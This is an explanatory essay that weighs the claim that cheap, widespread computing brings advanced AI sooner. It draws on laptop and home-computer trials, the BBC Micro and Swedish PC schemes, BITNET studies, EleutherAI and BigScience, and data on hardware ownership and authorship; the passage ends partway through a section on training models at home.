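# How widespread access to computing affects who can develop AI and when advanced AI arrives

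## What is claimed about cheap computing and AI?

Computers were once rare machines owned by governments, companies and universities. They are now household goods, and about three-quarters of the world's people use the internet. An old argument holds that this spread will bring advanced artificial intelligence (AI) sooner, because cheap computers let more people do AI research. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work. Forecasts of when it will arrive are called timelines.

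The argument has four links, and each of them can break.

1. Computers and networks reach more people. This fails to help if the newly connected get only a phone and a small data allowance, on which they can read and send messages but hardly write software.
2. Some of those people learn to program. If schooling, time or interest is what holds people back, a computer alone will change little.
3. Some of the new programmers do AI research. That step breaks if research takes advanced training, experienced colleagues or hardware that a home computer cannot replace.
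4. Their research brings advanced AI sooner. It may not, if progress depends so heavily on very large amounts of computing power that extra researchers without it add almost nothing.

Only some of the people who get computers learn to program, and only some of those programmers go into AI research, so the fractions multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a billion more people get computers, one in a hundred of them learns to program, and one in a thousand of those programmers goes into AI research. That would add 10,000 researchers, or 1,000 if the newcomers took up programming at a tenth of that rate. These numbers don't measure how much the extra researchers would achieve, which is the hardest part of the argument to check.

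Who can develop AI is also a separate question from when advanced AI arrives. Cheap computers could let far more people work on AI without changing the arrival date, if the newcomers mostly repeat or apply what leading laboratories already know. Conversely, even if access widened only a little, one outsider's idea could change the date if a laboratory with large machines took it up.

### Programs, models and the cost of making them

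A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out exactly. In ordinary software, a person writes those instructions, or nowadays often an AI system does. A modern AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a fairly short program combines with an input to produce an output. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a guess at the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model produces a whole answer by guessing one token after another.

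Training sets the model's numbers. A training program feeds text to the model, compares each predicted token with the one that actually came next, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It does this over trillions of tokens. Inference is running the finished model to get answers.

Training and running AI models both consist mostly of multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and FLOP/s is the number a machine does per second. "Compute" is the usual word for the computing power used for AI, whether measured as a total number of operations or as a rate. Most of this work runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that were first made for video games and do many calculations at once.

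As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token of training text, and inference takes about two FLOP per parameter per token of output. Training a small model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a GPU built for data centres, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so a single one would need more than fifty years. Producing one token with the finished model takes only about 16 billion FLOP, which a laptop can manage in a fraction of a second, so people can run models at home that they could not train there.

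Whether people can run and alter an AI model themselves depends on its developer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, and users send their questions over the internet. The most capable models at any given date, called frontier models, are currently closed, and open-weight models follow some months behind. *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates the gap at six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills.

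### Four things that "developing AI" can mean

People use the phrase for activities whose hardware needs run from a phone to a fleet of a million chips.

The least demanding way to work with AI is to use an existing model, either by asking a chatbot for help or by writing a program that sends requests to a model. A phone or a cheap laptop with an internet connection is enough, because the model runs in a company's data centre. Running an open-weight model on one's own machine requires better hardware, and memory is usually the limit. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes. Rounding each parameter to four bits cuts that to 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A trillion-parameter model still needs 500 gigabytes after the same rounding, which takes a server with about eight data-centre GPUs.

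Adapting a model means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions or text in a language it handles badly. The common shortcut is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. One good gaming GPU is enough for a small model, while the largest open-weight models require one or more eight-GPU servers.

Inventing a method can mean designing a new kind of model, improving a training procedure or finding a new way to examine what goes on inside a model. The amount of hardware needed varies. A researcher can try many ideas on a tiny model with one GPU, but showing that an idea still works in large models can take hundreds or thousands of GPUs, which are very unevenly distributed across universities and countries. Researchers call the compute used to try out ideas experimental compute, to distinguish it from the compute used to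 train or serve a finished product.

Only a few organisations can train a frontier model. Epoch AI's best guess, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, is that three of them (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. That averages at most about 1.3 million each, and a single training run uses only some of those because the companies also need chips for research and serving customers. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

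The argument about cheap computing depends mainly on people who start with an inexpensive computer and invent methods that improve AI. Owning a cheap computer does not enable someone to carry out a frontier training run, and people discover nothing about AI merely by using a chatbot, although their subscriptions help pay for the laboratories' chips.

### How computing spread

Mainframes in the 1950s and 1960s filled rooms. A programmer typically handed a stack of punched cards to an operator and came back hours later for the result. Time-sharing, which spread during the 1960s, let dozens of people work on one machine from separate terminals, but an institution still decided who got an account.

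Home computers let people program without going through a gatekeeper. Apple, Commodore and Tandy all released ready-built machines in 1977, and many home computers of that generation started up in BASIC, a simple programming language, so owners could begin typing in a program seconds after switching on. From the 1990s, they could also find free programming tools, other people's code and, increasingly, research papers on the web.

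Two later changes affected AI more directly. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computers by the hour over the internet, a service now called cloud computing, which let people use machines they could not have afforded to buy. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that lets programmers run general calculations on its graphics chips. Researchers could then get a chip well suited to training neural networks, the family of models behind modern AI, for the price of a video game graphics card. Video game players had already paid for much of the chips' development.

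A New York Times article carried by the Las Vegas Sun (2019) said that every big step in computing, from mainframe to personal computer to internet to smartphone, let more people invent. It made no claim about when advanced AI would arrive. It focused on the fear that AI was reversing this pattern. Researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had estimated that the number of calculations needed to lead in tasks such as language understanding had grown 300,000-fold in six years. OpenAI had just beaten the world champions at the video game Dota 2 after spending millions of dollars to rent chips. "The universities cannot compete," said Craig Knoblock, who ran a research institute at the University of Southern California. John Platt of Google was more hopeful and pointed to the company's smaller, faster models, which more people could train and use.

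Knoblock's worry has proved right for frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing costs were almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Platt's hope has held up better for using and adapting models, since people can now do a lot with a laptop or a single GPU.

### Billions of users, millions of programmers, five large owners

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, up from 6.1 billion a year earlier. Another 2 billion remain offline. The share of people online is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries.

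Internet use is a poor measure of who has a machine they can program on. ITU counts people as internet users whatever device they use, and for many that device is a phone. In low-income countries, only 57% of people aged ten and over own a phone. The average mobile broadband subscription there carries 3.4 gigabytes a month, so downloading the 4-gigabyte model described above would use more than a month's traffic. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1% of average national income per person, three times the level that ITU treats as affordable.

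Programmers are harder to count. The largest figure comes from GitHub, Microsoft's website for storing and sharing code. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that GitHub had 225 million users. It had 100 million in early 2023 and 180 million in September 2025, according to a Chinese article, 极客公园's *不写代码的人，正在涌入GitHub* ("People who don't write code are pouring into GitHub", 2026). The article notes that one person may hold several accounts and that many users clearly do not program for a living. Some of the popular projects on the site are collections of classical poetry or life advice.

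Activity on the site has grown even faster than the number of accounts, and much of the growth comes from machines. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) summarises GitHub's yearly report, *Octoverse*, for the twelve months to September 2026. Commits (saved changes to code) rose from 12.9 billion to 34.3 billion in a year. In September, more than 40% of pull requests (proposals to change a project) began as a draft by an AI agent, up from 17% in March. GitHub regards the 40% as a minimum because it counts only the agents it detects. A rise in commits therefore no longer shows that more people are programming.

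SlashData's *Global Developer Population* (2025) provides a better estimate of the number of people who program: 48.4 million worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, little more than a fifth of GitHub's later count of users. The company surveys more than 10,000 developers at a time and calibrates the answers against employment statistics and activity on programming sites. Its estimate works out to about one developer for every 130 people online, close to the one in a hundred in the invented example. But this is an average over everyone already online, and the people who come online next are on the whole poorer and less well equipped, so the rate among them could be much lower.

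The mix of developers has also changed. SlashData found that the number of professionals grew from 21.8 million to 36.5 million between early 2022 and early 2025, while the number of amateurs fell by more than a million in the last year of that period. The decline in amateurs fits poorly with the argument, which is mainly about amateurs who start on a cheap machine at home. SlashData says professionals have traditionally come from this group.

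AI hardware has far fewer owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate converts different chips into H100 equivalents using their top speed on paper, which only roughly matches their usefulness in practice. It covers data-centre chips but not the gaming GPUs in people's homes, so it understates what individuals have. Still, Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. By comparison, the number of internet users grew by about 3% in the past year.

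The companies that own AI chips are not always the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, and the five big owners also use their chips to choose advertisements and run search. Of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than a quarter. A student can also rent a GPU by the hour from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but can't rent hundreds of thousands of them.

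## Does giving people computers make them programmers?

Families with computers are on average richer and better educated than families without, so their children might have learned to program anyway. Economists avoid this problem by using a lottery to choose which children receive a computer. The winners and losers start out alike on average, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the computers are the likely cause.

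### Laptops in Peruvian schools

The largest of these trials took place in Peru. In 2005 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced One Laptop per Child, a plan to give children in poor regions a sturdy "$100 laptop" called the XO. Governments paid about $200 per laptop, and Peru handed out 902,000, more than any other country. The Peruvian government chose 39 applications for the XO, including a word processor, games, music software and three programming environments, so a child could start programming without installing anything.

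Few children who were given laptops seem to have done much programming. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) studied 319 rural primary schools, 209 of which had won laptops in a lottery. After about 15 months, the winning schools had 1.18 computers per pupil and the others had 0.12. In usage records from the laptops of about three-quarters of the sampled pupils, programming software made up 5% of the applications opened, compared with 18% for games and 14% for music. Pupils who opened programming software may not have written a program in it. But a few children could still have programmed every day, since the 5% is an average.

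*Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) followed a different set of 531 rural schools for ten years, 296 of which had received laptops through the lottery. It found no significant effect on academic performance, finishing primary or secondary school, or going to university. It found some evidence that pupils in the laptop schools repeated a year more often. The comparison weakened somewhat over time because the other schools also began to receive laptops and had 0.4 per pupil by 2019.

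In 2013 the team visited 140 of these schools and tested the older pupils. Those in the laptop schools were better at using the XO by about 0.4 standard deviations, which would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 66th percentile. They were only slightly better with an ordinary PC, and no better at using the internet. The team did not test whether pupils could program. What the researchers call a coding test gave pupils three minutes to match digits with symbols, as a measure of mental speed and memory.

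The Peruvian results also can't show whether laptops draw people into computing at university, because only 6% of these pupils entered higher education. Uruguay distributed 585,000 XO laptops, and *Technology and Educational Choices* (Yanguas, 2020) compared age groups with more and less exposure to the programme. According to Cueto and colleagues' summary, laptops did not change how many people went to university, but there was some evidence that students moved from science and technology degrees towards social science. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument about cheap computing were right. The evidence is weaker than a lottery would give, because the age groups may also have differed in other ways.

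One reason for the poor results in Peru may be that the children had nobody to show them what the machines could do. Many of their teachers had attended a training course but were no better at using computers afterwards than teachers elsewhere, and they used computers in class for less than one extra hour a week. The laptops also came without internet access. Schools in Peru that got internet access saw small gains in test scores that grew over five years, according to a separate study that Cueto and colleagues cite. Cueto and Beuermann, in *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, suggest studying whether AI could now provide more personal teaching, which the children in these trials did not have.

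### Computers at home

Only about a fifth of the rural pupils took their laptops home from school, according to VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), a summary by the researchers. Programmers' childhood stories are mostly about having a computer at home and hours of free time to explore it, so trials of home computers match those stories more closely.

In *One Laptop per Child at Home*, Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues (2015) used a lottery to give about 1,000 XO laptops to primary school children in Lima, Peru, for use at home. The winners scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher on a test of using the XO, though their teachers reported that they made less effort at school. They were no better at using a Windows PC or the internet (Beuermann and colleagues, 2013). Since their skills didn't carry over, the children probably learned how to operate the XO but little about how computers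 work. Some of the skill at using the XO spread to the winners' close friends and classmates.

Romania's government ranked low-income families by income and gave those below a cut-off a voucher towards a home computer. Families just above the cut-off had almost the same incomes as those just below it, so comparing the two groups is nearly as good as assigning vouchers by lottery, at least for families near the cut-off. *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital* (Malamud and Pop-Eleches, 2010) found that children in families with vouchers got lower school grades in maths, English and Romanian but did better on a test of computer skills. There was some evidence that they also did better on a test of abstract reasoning. The harm to grades seemed smaller where parents set rules about homework and computer use. The main results of the Lima and Romanian studies are about using a computer,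 and neither includes an effect on programming.

The Californian trial gives the most detail about how children spent their time. Fairlie and Robinson (2013), in *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement*, recruited 1,123 pupils without a home computer from 15 schools. Most were 12 or 13 years old. A lottery gave 559 of them a refurbished PC during the autumn, with Windows and Microsoft Office but no training. The rest waited until the end of the school year. By then, 81% of the lottery winners reported having a computer, against 26% of the others, some of whose families had bought one.

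The winners used computers for about two and a half hours a week more than the others did. They spent about 50 minutes of that on schoolwork, 50 on games, 35 on social networking and 25 on email. Time in the "other" category, where programming would most naturally fall, rose by ten minutes a week, too little to distinguish from chance. Fairlie and Robinson also asked whether pupils knew how to do six things on a computer, such as emailing a file or creating a folder. The skill closest to programming was entering a formula in a spreadsheet, which about a fifth of the pupils without a free computer said they could do. The winners were no more likely to say they could. Grades and test scores did not change either.

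All these children came from families that had not bought a computer for themselves, so the results are good evidence of what happens when access widens, but not of what a computer does for a child who badly wants one. The Californian results also cover less than one school year, and few people become programmers that quickly.

### Britain's BBC Micro and Sweden's home PCs

People who believe that home computers have a large effect often cite Britain in the 1980s. In January 1982 the BBC launched its Computer Literacy Project, a set of television programmes and courses built around a home computer commissioned from Acorn, a small company in Cambridge. The BBC expected to sell 12,000 of these BBC Micros. Four years later it was preparing to celebrate the 500,000th, according to Blyth's *The legacy of BBC Micro*. The television programmes reached 16% of adults, and by 1986 Acorn was advertising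 a later version of the computer as the one used in 92% of secondary schools. Acorn's engineers went on to design the ARM processor, and chips descended from it now run most of the world's smartphones.

In 2012 Blyth surveyed people who had been interested in computing in the 1980s, and 292 completed the questionnaire. Of those who had used a BBC Micro, 82% had written programs on it. One respondent, Dan, followed almost exactly the path that the argument about cheap computing describes. Dan, who wrote "I owe my career to the BBC Micro," had earned a PhD in AI, founded companies in Silicon Valley and worked for Apple and Google.

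The survey can't show how common that path was. Blyth emailed the questionnaire to about 150 people chosen for their success in digital and creative industries and invited others on Twitter. People who had played games on a BBC Micro and then gone into unrelated work had little reason to reply. It is also hard to credit one machine. Dan, for example, was already fascinated by computers at 13, after his mother brought home a Sinclair ZX81, a cheaper rival that sold 1.5 million units. Blyth asks whether more people would have taken up programming anyway in a decade full of cheap home computers.

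Evening classes provide better evidence that the project got people to learn. A guide to part-time courses in London listed 106 computer courses in the year the project began and 299 three years later. Beginners' courses grew especially fast, and some courses mentioned the BBC by name. But the boom in other home computers could also have drawn people to classes, and the share of students arriving at university with a computing qualification had been rising since 1979, before the BBC Micro existed.

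Even if the project did create many programmers, the computer was only one part of the project. The BBC also ran a referral service that directed callers to local courses and clubs, and it had taken 120,000 enquiries by November 1982. *30 Hour BASIC*, a programming guide for complete beginners, sold at least 150,000 copies. Like other home computers of its time, the BBC Micro started up in BASIC, which pushed its owners towards programming. The Californian pupils, by contrast, got a PC that opened on the Windows desktop, with easy access to games and social networks, and they got no book about programming.

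Sweden's home PC scheme put computers into homes faster. From 1998 to 2001, Swedes obtained 850,000 computers through it, enough for almost a quarter of the country's households. In Reuters' *How Sweden became the Silicon Valley of Europe*, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, who founded the payments company Klarna, gives the scheme much of the credit for his success. His family had a low income, his mother bought a computer the day after the scheme began, and he started coding on it at 16. Reuters also mentions Sweden's early investment in broadband and a welfare system that makes it less risky to start a company, and any of these three could have helped Klarna or Spotify.

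Internetmuseum's *Home PC reform gives one million Swedes their first computer* reports that 71% of buyers felt they knew more about computers afterwards. This is the only figure on what buyers learned, and it is self-reported. The scheme cost taxpayers four billion kronor, or about 4,700 kronor per computer.

Neither country had a similar group of people without the computers, so nobody knows how many programmers there would have been otherwise. No later study appears to have estimated this. A researcher could still compare British local education authorities, which differed widely in how well they trained teachers to use the machines. In Sweden, a researcher could compare people who were 12 when the scheme began, and so could use a home computer as children, with people who were already 25. The nearest Swedish evidence concerns later programmes that gave pupils laptops at school. *Teaching,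 technology and test scores* (2023) compares schools that adopted them at different times and finds no important average effect on test scores in language and maths at about age 12. Pupils with highly educated parents did improve in Swedish and English, which suggests that a laptop helps more when a child already has other advantages.

Surveys of programmers have the same weakness as Blyth's. *Summary Analysis of the 2017 GitHub Open Source Survey* (2017) reports when people involved in open-source software first had regular access to a computer with an internet connection. Of the 3,711 who answered that question, 75% had it before they turned 18. About two-thirds of respondents first had it at home. We can't tell whether this made a difference without the same figures for similar people who never wrote software. But an early start online is not essential, since a quarter of those who answered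 the question first had such access as adults.

### Why a trial could miss the researchers

The trials and the success stories can both be right, because a trial measures what happens to the average child and the success stories are about a tiny minority. The argument about AI depends on that minority.

Suppose that one child in 10,000 would become an AI researcher without a free laptop, and that a laptop doubles the rate. Among 1,000 children, the expected number of researchers would be 0.1 without laptops and 0.2 with them. The chance of seeing none would be about 90% without laptops and 82% with them, so a trial of this size can't detect the effect, even if it follows the children for thirty years.

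A trial would need about 235,000 children with laptops and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling by the usual statistical standard. Sweden's scheme was big enough but had no comparison group. If each of its 850,000 computers had reached one child, a doubling would have produced 85 extra researchers, but nobody could have told them apart from those who would have gone into AI anyway. The Lima trial had a comparison group but was a few hundred times too small. Fairlie and Robinson checked for effects among the strongest pupils, but even this doesn't help much, since the top 5% of their sample was only 56 children.

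The average results are therefore weak evidence for or against the claim that laptops produce AI researchers. A trial with 1,000 laptops would fail to detect a halving of the rate at which people become researchers, too. Laptops might also be an expensive way to find researchers. At $200 each, and with the same invented numbers, producing one more researcher would take $2 million of laptops.

Learning to program is much more common than becoming an AI researcher, so the trials' small size is a weaker reason for not measuring it. If one child in a hundred would learn to program without a laptop, a trial with about 2,300 children in each group would probably detect a doubling of that rate. It would need more children if the lottery chose whole schools, because children in the same school resemble one another. Trials like the Peruvian ones could include enough children, and a short programming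 test at the end would have supplied the missing evidence.

### What exposure and schooling add

Research suggests that the people around a child strongly influence whether the child becomes an inventor. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) linked patents to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half, and the gap remained among children with similar maths scores in primary school. Children whose families moved to an area with many inventors were more likely to become inventors.

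They also tended to invent the same kinds of things as the adults nearby. *Understanding and improving social factors in education* (2023) gives the examples of children who grow up near Silicon Valley, who are more likely to invent software, and children in the Midwest, who are more likely to invent medical devices. Good schools or well-off parents would help a child in any field, so this match suggests a narrower cause, such as knowing an adult who does the work. Girls were more likely to invent in a field if they grew up near women who did so, while nearby male inventors made no such difference.

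Patents are a rough stand-in for AI research, but the pattern fits what Blyth's respondents remembered. When she asked what had first interested them in computers, the most common answer was a computer in the family home and an enthusiastic parent, usually the father. Many then taught themselves from magazines and books. *The long-term effect of childhood exposure to technology using surrogates* (Klosin and Mühlbach, 2022), a Danish draft study, similarly estimates that children whose parents used computers more at work ranked somewhat higher in income in their late forties. Such parents may differ from others in many ways, though, and income doesn't show whether the children learned to program.

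In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed teenagers who had already shown great talent by competing in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading maths contest for school pupils. Those with higher scores later produced more mathematical research. But among teenagers with equal scores, those from poorer countries produced less of it than those from rich countries and were less likely to become researchers.

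This supports part of the argument about cheap computing, since it means some talented people never do the research they could have done. It also suggests that a computer alone would not be enough for many of them. Mathematics needs little equipment, and these teenagers had already found enough teaching to reach the world's hardest school contest. They more plausibly lacked a good university nearby, a salary for doing research, or colleagues working on the same problems. Online courses and shared code can replace some of the teaching and some of the colleagues, but not the salary.

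## Do networks let more people do research?

A talented person with a computer may still have nobody to do research with, and a network can help them find collaborators. The best evidence comes from BITNET, an academic network that began in 1981 with a link between the City University of New York and Yale. It carried email and files, and its users ran mailing lists on almost 3,000 subjects, including one where organic chemists could look for people to work with. The network had 36 members in 1983 and 248 in 1987, and 365 US universities had joined by 1990. It closed in 1996, after the internet had overtaken it.

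### What BITNET changed

Universities joined the network in different years, so economists can compare those that had just joined with those that had not yet joined. They subtract the change in research output at the universities that had not joined from the change over the same years at those that had. The difference is the effect of the network, if output at both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

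*ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022) applied this method to university-owned patents, counting inventors within 15 miles of each campus. Patenting in the two groups had followed similar trends before the first group joined. The heads of computing centres, rather than the researchers, decided when to join, so it is unlikely that universities joined because their inventors were about to become more productive.

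Joining BITNET added about 0.3 university patents a year per 100,000 people living nearby, or 34% of the average for connected universities. But many universities hardly patented at all, and a statistical method better suited to such data gives an increase of about 11%. Roughly three-quarters of the extra patents had more than one inventor, and most of those came from teams with at least one new member. The gains were much larger outside cities. After a university joined, its average patent received about 13% fewer citations, so the additional patents were probably a little less important than the earlier ones.

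Wernsdorf and colleagues found no detectable change in patents by company inventors who had no connection to a university. This was a check on the method, since a local economic boom would have raised company patents too. The result is weak evidence about whether networks help outsiders, because these inventors had no access to BITNET. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a gain as large as the one at universities. An earlier study, which Wernsdorf and colleagues cite, is a closer test. In it, Forman and van Zeebroeck studied companies that did get basic internet access and found no effect on their inventors' productivity.

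The benefits were also uneven among universities. In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006) studied papers from 270 US universities in seven leading electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991. They divided the universities into three tiers of 90 by research funding. Once both universities in a pair had joined BITNET, they were about 40% more likely to publish together in a given year. For pairs of a top-tier and a middle-tier university, the increase was 133%. Pairs that included a bottom-tier university showed no clear gain.

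Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that BITNET let researchers divide up the work. A top university might have the grants and specialised equipment, and colleagues at a middle-tier university could analyse the data once it was easy to send. The increase was largest for top and middle-tier universities close to each other, such as MIT and Northeastern University in the Boston area, so email seems to have worked best alongside meetings in person. The seven journals published a fairly constant number of papers, so the study can show who took part in research but not whether research as a whole went faster.

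### Would it work for the self-taught?

The people in both studies already had training and an academic post, and many had useful contacts. Agrawal and Goldfarb checked the biographies of the researchers in 163 of the collaborations and found that a significant fraction were between people who had once been at the same university, mostly as professor and student. A self-taught programmer has no former supervisor to work with. Of the researchers studied, those at bottom-tier universities were probably the closest to being in that position, and they gained least.

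On the other hand, BITNET offered far less than today's internet. Its users had no web, video lectures or websites full of working code. These resources could matter more to a beginner than email does to a professor.

Free courses reach the most people. Coursera (2025), a company that hosts online courses, counted more than 8 million enrolments in courses on generative AI, with more from India than from any other country. But most people who enrol in such courses don't finish. Huegle, Michaeli and Seegerer (2024) cite a completion rate of 12.5% for Stanford University's introductory courses in AI and machine learning. At that rate, 8 million enrolments would lead to a million completions, and people who finish an introductory course still have much more to learn before they can do research.

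Shared code is more useful to people who are nearly ready to do research. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of experimental papers that linked to their code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, and the share using open datasets rose from 68% to 91%. The number of papers grew tenfold in the same period, so newcomers now have far more code to start from, though not all of it works. Coakley and colleagues checked only whether a paper mentioned a link, and they cite an older test in which researchers could run the code from 48% of 601 computer science papers.

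Open competitions let people prove themselves without a degree or an employer. In 2009 Netflix paid $1 million to the team that most improved its film recommendations. The winners included professional researchers from AT&T and two engineers from Montreal who were new to the subject. The engineers had done well on their own, but they won by teaming up with specialists, much as the middle-tier universities gained by working with top ones.

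### EleutherAI and BigScience

EleutherAI is the clearest case of amateurs doing AI research over a network. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat service popular with video game players. They wanted to build a public version of GPT-3, OpenAI's closed language model. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) report in *EleutherAI* that most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. The group assembled the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, and then released a series of models. The largest, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022 and was the biggest English language model that anyone could download at the time. It had 20 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3.

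Phang and colleagues thank the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda Labs, Google's TPU Research Cloud, the AI company Stability AI, the investor Nat Friedman and others for money and the compute to train these models.

Phang and colleagues also say that some people with little background in computer science and no research experience became core contributors, or even led projects, within weeks. The argument about cheap computing predicts this, but the evidence is an anecdote from the group's own members, who don't say how many such people there were. They acknowledge that volunteers lost interest or delivered work late, and that better-funded laboratories could take ideas from the public discussions and publish them first. That is unfair to the volunteers, but their ideas could still speed up AI.

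In August 2025 EleutherAI ran its first Summer of Open AI Research, in which experienced researchers guided newcomers through small projects online. EleutherAI had expected about 100 applications and received more than 500. It accepted 142 people, and 99 were still active at the end. At least four papers were accepted at conference workshops, which are usually easier to get into than the main conferences. The four papers have 27 authors between them, and for most of the participants involved it was their first publication. So with a mentor and a team, a fair number of beginners can publish a first paper. But the programme was also open to university students, and EleutherAI doesn't report how many of the successful participants were self-taught.

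EleutherAI has become more like an ordinary research institute. The NonProfit Times reported that its leaders wrote in 2023 that most contributors could not keep up research alongside a full-time job, and they set up a non-profit so that more than 20 people could work full time. Money has been hard to find. Stella Biderman, who runs the institute, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, 2025) that foundations keep asking how they can be sure it won't "pull an OpenAI", which also began as a non-profit. In 2026 EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. Because large models are much easier to get than they were in 2020, it now concentrates on studying how models learn and how to make open-weight models safer. Anyone can still join the Discord server, but EleutherAI asks people who come to learn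 about AI research to mainly watch.

BigScience was larger and less open to amateurs. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, started it in 2021 as a year-long project and brought together more than 1,000 researchers, many of them from universities and companies. They coordinated in an invitation-only chat group. The French government provided time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. They trained BLOOM there on 384 data-centre GPUs for about three and a half months. The model has 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. BigScience released it in July 2022, two years after GPT-3, and then wound down as planned. Hugging Face later ran a similar project, BigCode, for models that write software.

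Both groups showed that people who had never met could build a large language model together, but they could not have done it without borrowing large computers from willing owners.

### Who publishes AI research now?

If networks are drawing new people into AI research, those people should appear as authors on papers. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies computer science papers on arXiv, a free website where researchers post papers, often before other experts have reviewed them. It divides credit for each paper equally among its authors, so four co-authors each get a quarter of a paper. The number of papers equals the number of authors multiplied by the average output per author, so growth in papers must come from more authors, higher average output, or both.

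Growth in the number of authors accounts for about 103% of the growth in AI papers between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. The figure is above 100% because average output per author fell slightly. AI research grew by adding people, as we would expect if cheap computing let more people do research, though better-paid jobs in AI would have had the same effect. But most authors new to arXiv's computer science section had already published elsewhere, so much of the growth came from existing researchers.

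The new authors are also concentrated in certain countries. Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2025), in *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, sorted papers at three leading conferences by the country of the authors' institutions. At NeurIPS, one of the largest, among papers whose origin could be identified, the share from high-income countries fell from 94% in 2017 to 70% in 2025. The share from upper-middle-income countries, which include China, rose from 5% to 29%. Lower-middle-income and low-income countries, which include India and most of Africa, together had 1% in both years.

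Counts by Bakhtiarifard and colleagues show that research has spread well beyond the rich countries, while the poorer half of the world has only kept pace with the field's growth, rising from about 7 papers to 44. This differs from their own conclusion that the distribution has become more skewed. Hundreds of millions of people in those poorer countries came online in the same period, so this is fairly strong evidence that internet access alone does not bring people into the main AI conferences. The counts could miss some people who learned online and then moved, since a Nigerian researcher at an American university counts as American.

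The main conferences may also overlook research that matters more locally. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025), a survey of research on language technology for African languages, found 21 papers by 78 researchers from 2006 and about 1,900 papers in total, though some of their authors work outside Africa.

No one appears to have counted how many authors at these conferences have no institution. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues could not assign a country to about 20% of the papers at NeurIPS in 2025, but many of these have missing or ambiguous entries, so the figure is not an estimate of independent researchers.

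### What the leading laboratories still publish

Newcomers can learn only from what other people publish, and the leading laboratories have become more secretive about their best models. EleutherAI could try to copy GPT-3 because OpenAI had described its size, its design and the mix of text used to train it. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld all of this, citing competition and safety. Outsiders may now spend months rediscovering something a laboratory already knows.

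Conference papers offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had declined by 2024. They suggest that companies may not be publishing the work closest to their products. But the total number of papers was growing quickly, so a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers from companies. The figures also don't separate the few laboratories that train frontier models from the rest of industry.

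Several developers of open-weight models publish detailed accounts of how they trained them. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, disclosed that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what Meta reported for a comparable model. Anyone with an internet connection can read how DeepSeek did it, even without the hardware to repeat the run.

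## Who has the hardware that AI research needs?

A typical university researcher can use about four GPUs at one time. Repeating DeepSeek-V3's training run on four GPUs like the ones DeepSeek used would take 80 years, though most AI research involves much smaller models.

### At home

People who work alone usually start with a gaming card. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) estimated how long different GPUs would take to train well-known models by timing a few training steps and extrapolating. One RTX 3090, a gaming card that cost $1,300 at the time, would take about a year to train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. Two would take 109 days, less than a third as long, probably because splitting the model between them frees memory that can speed up training. A hobbyist could therefore train a small language model from scratch, but couldn't train a new one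 to test every idea.

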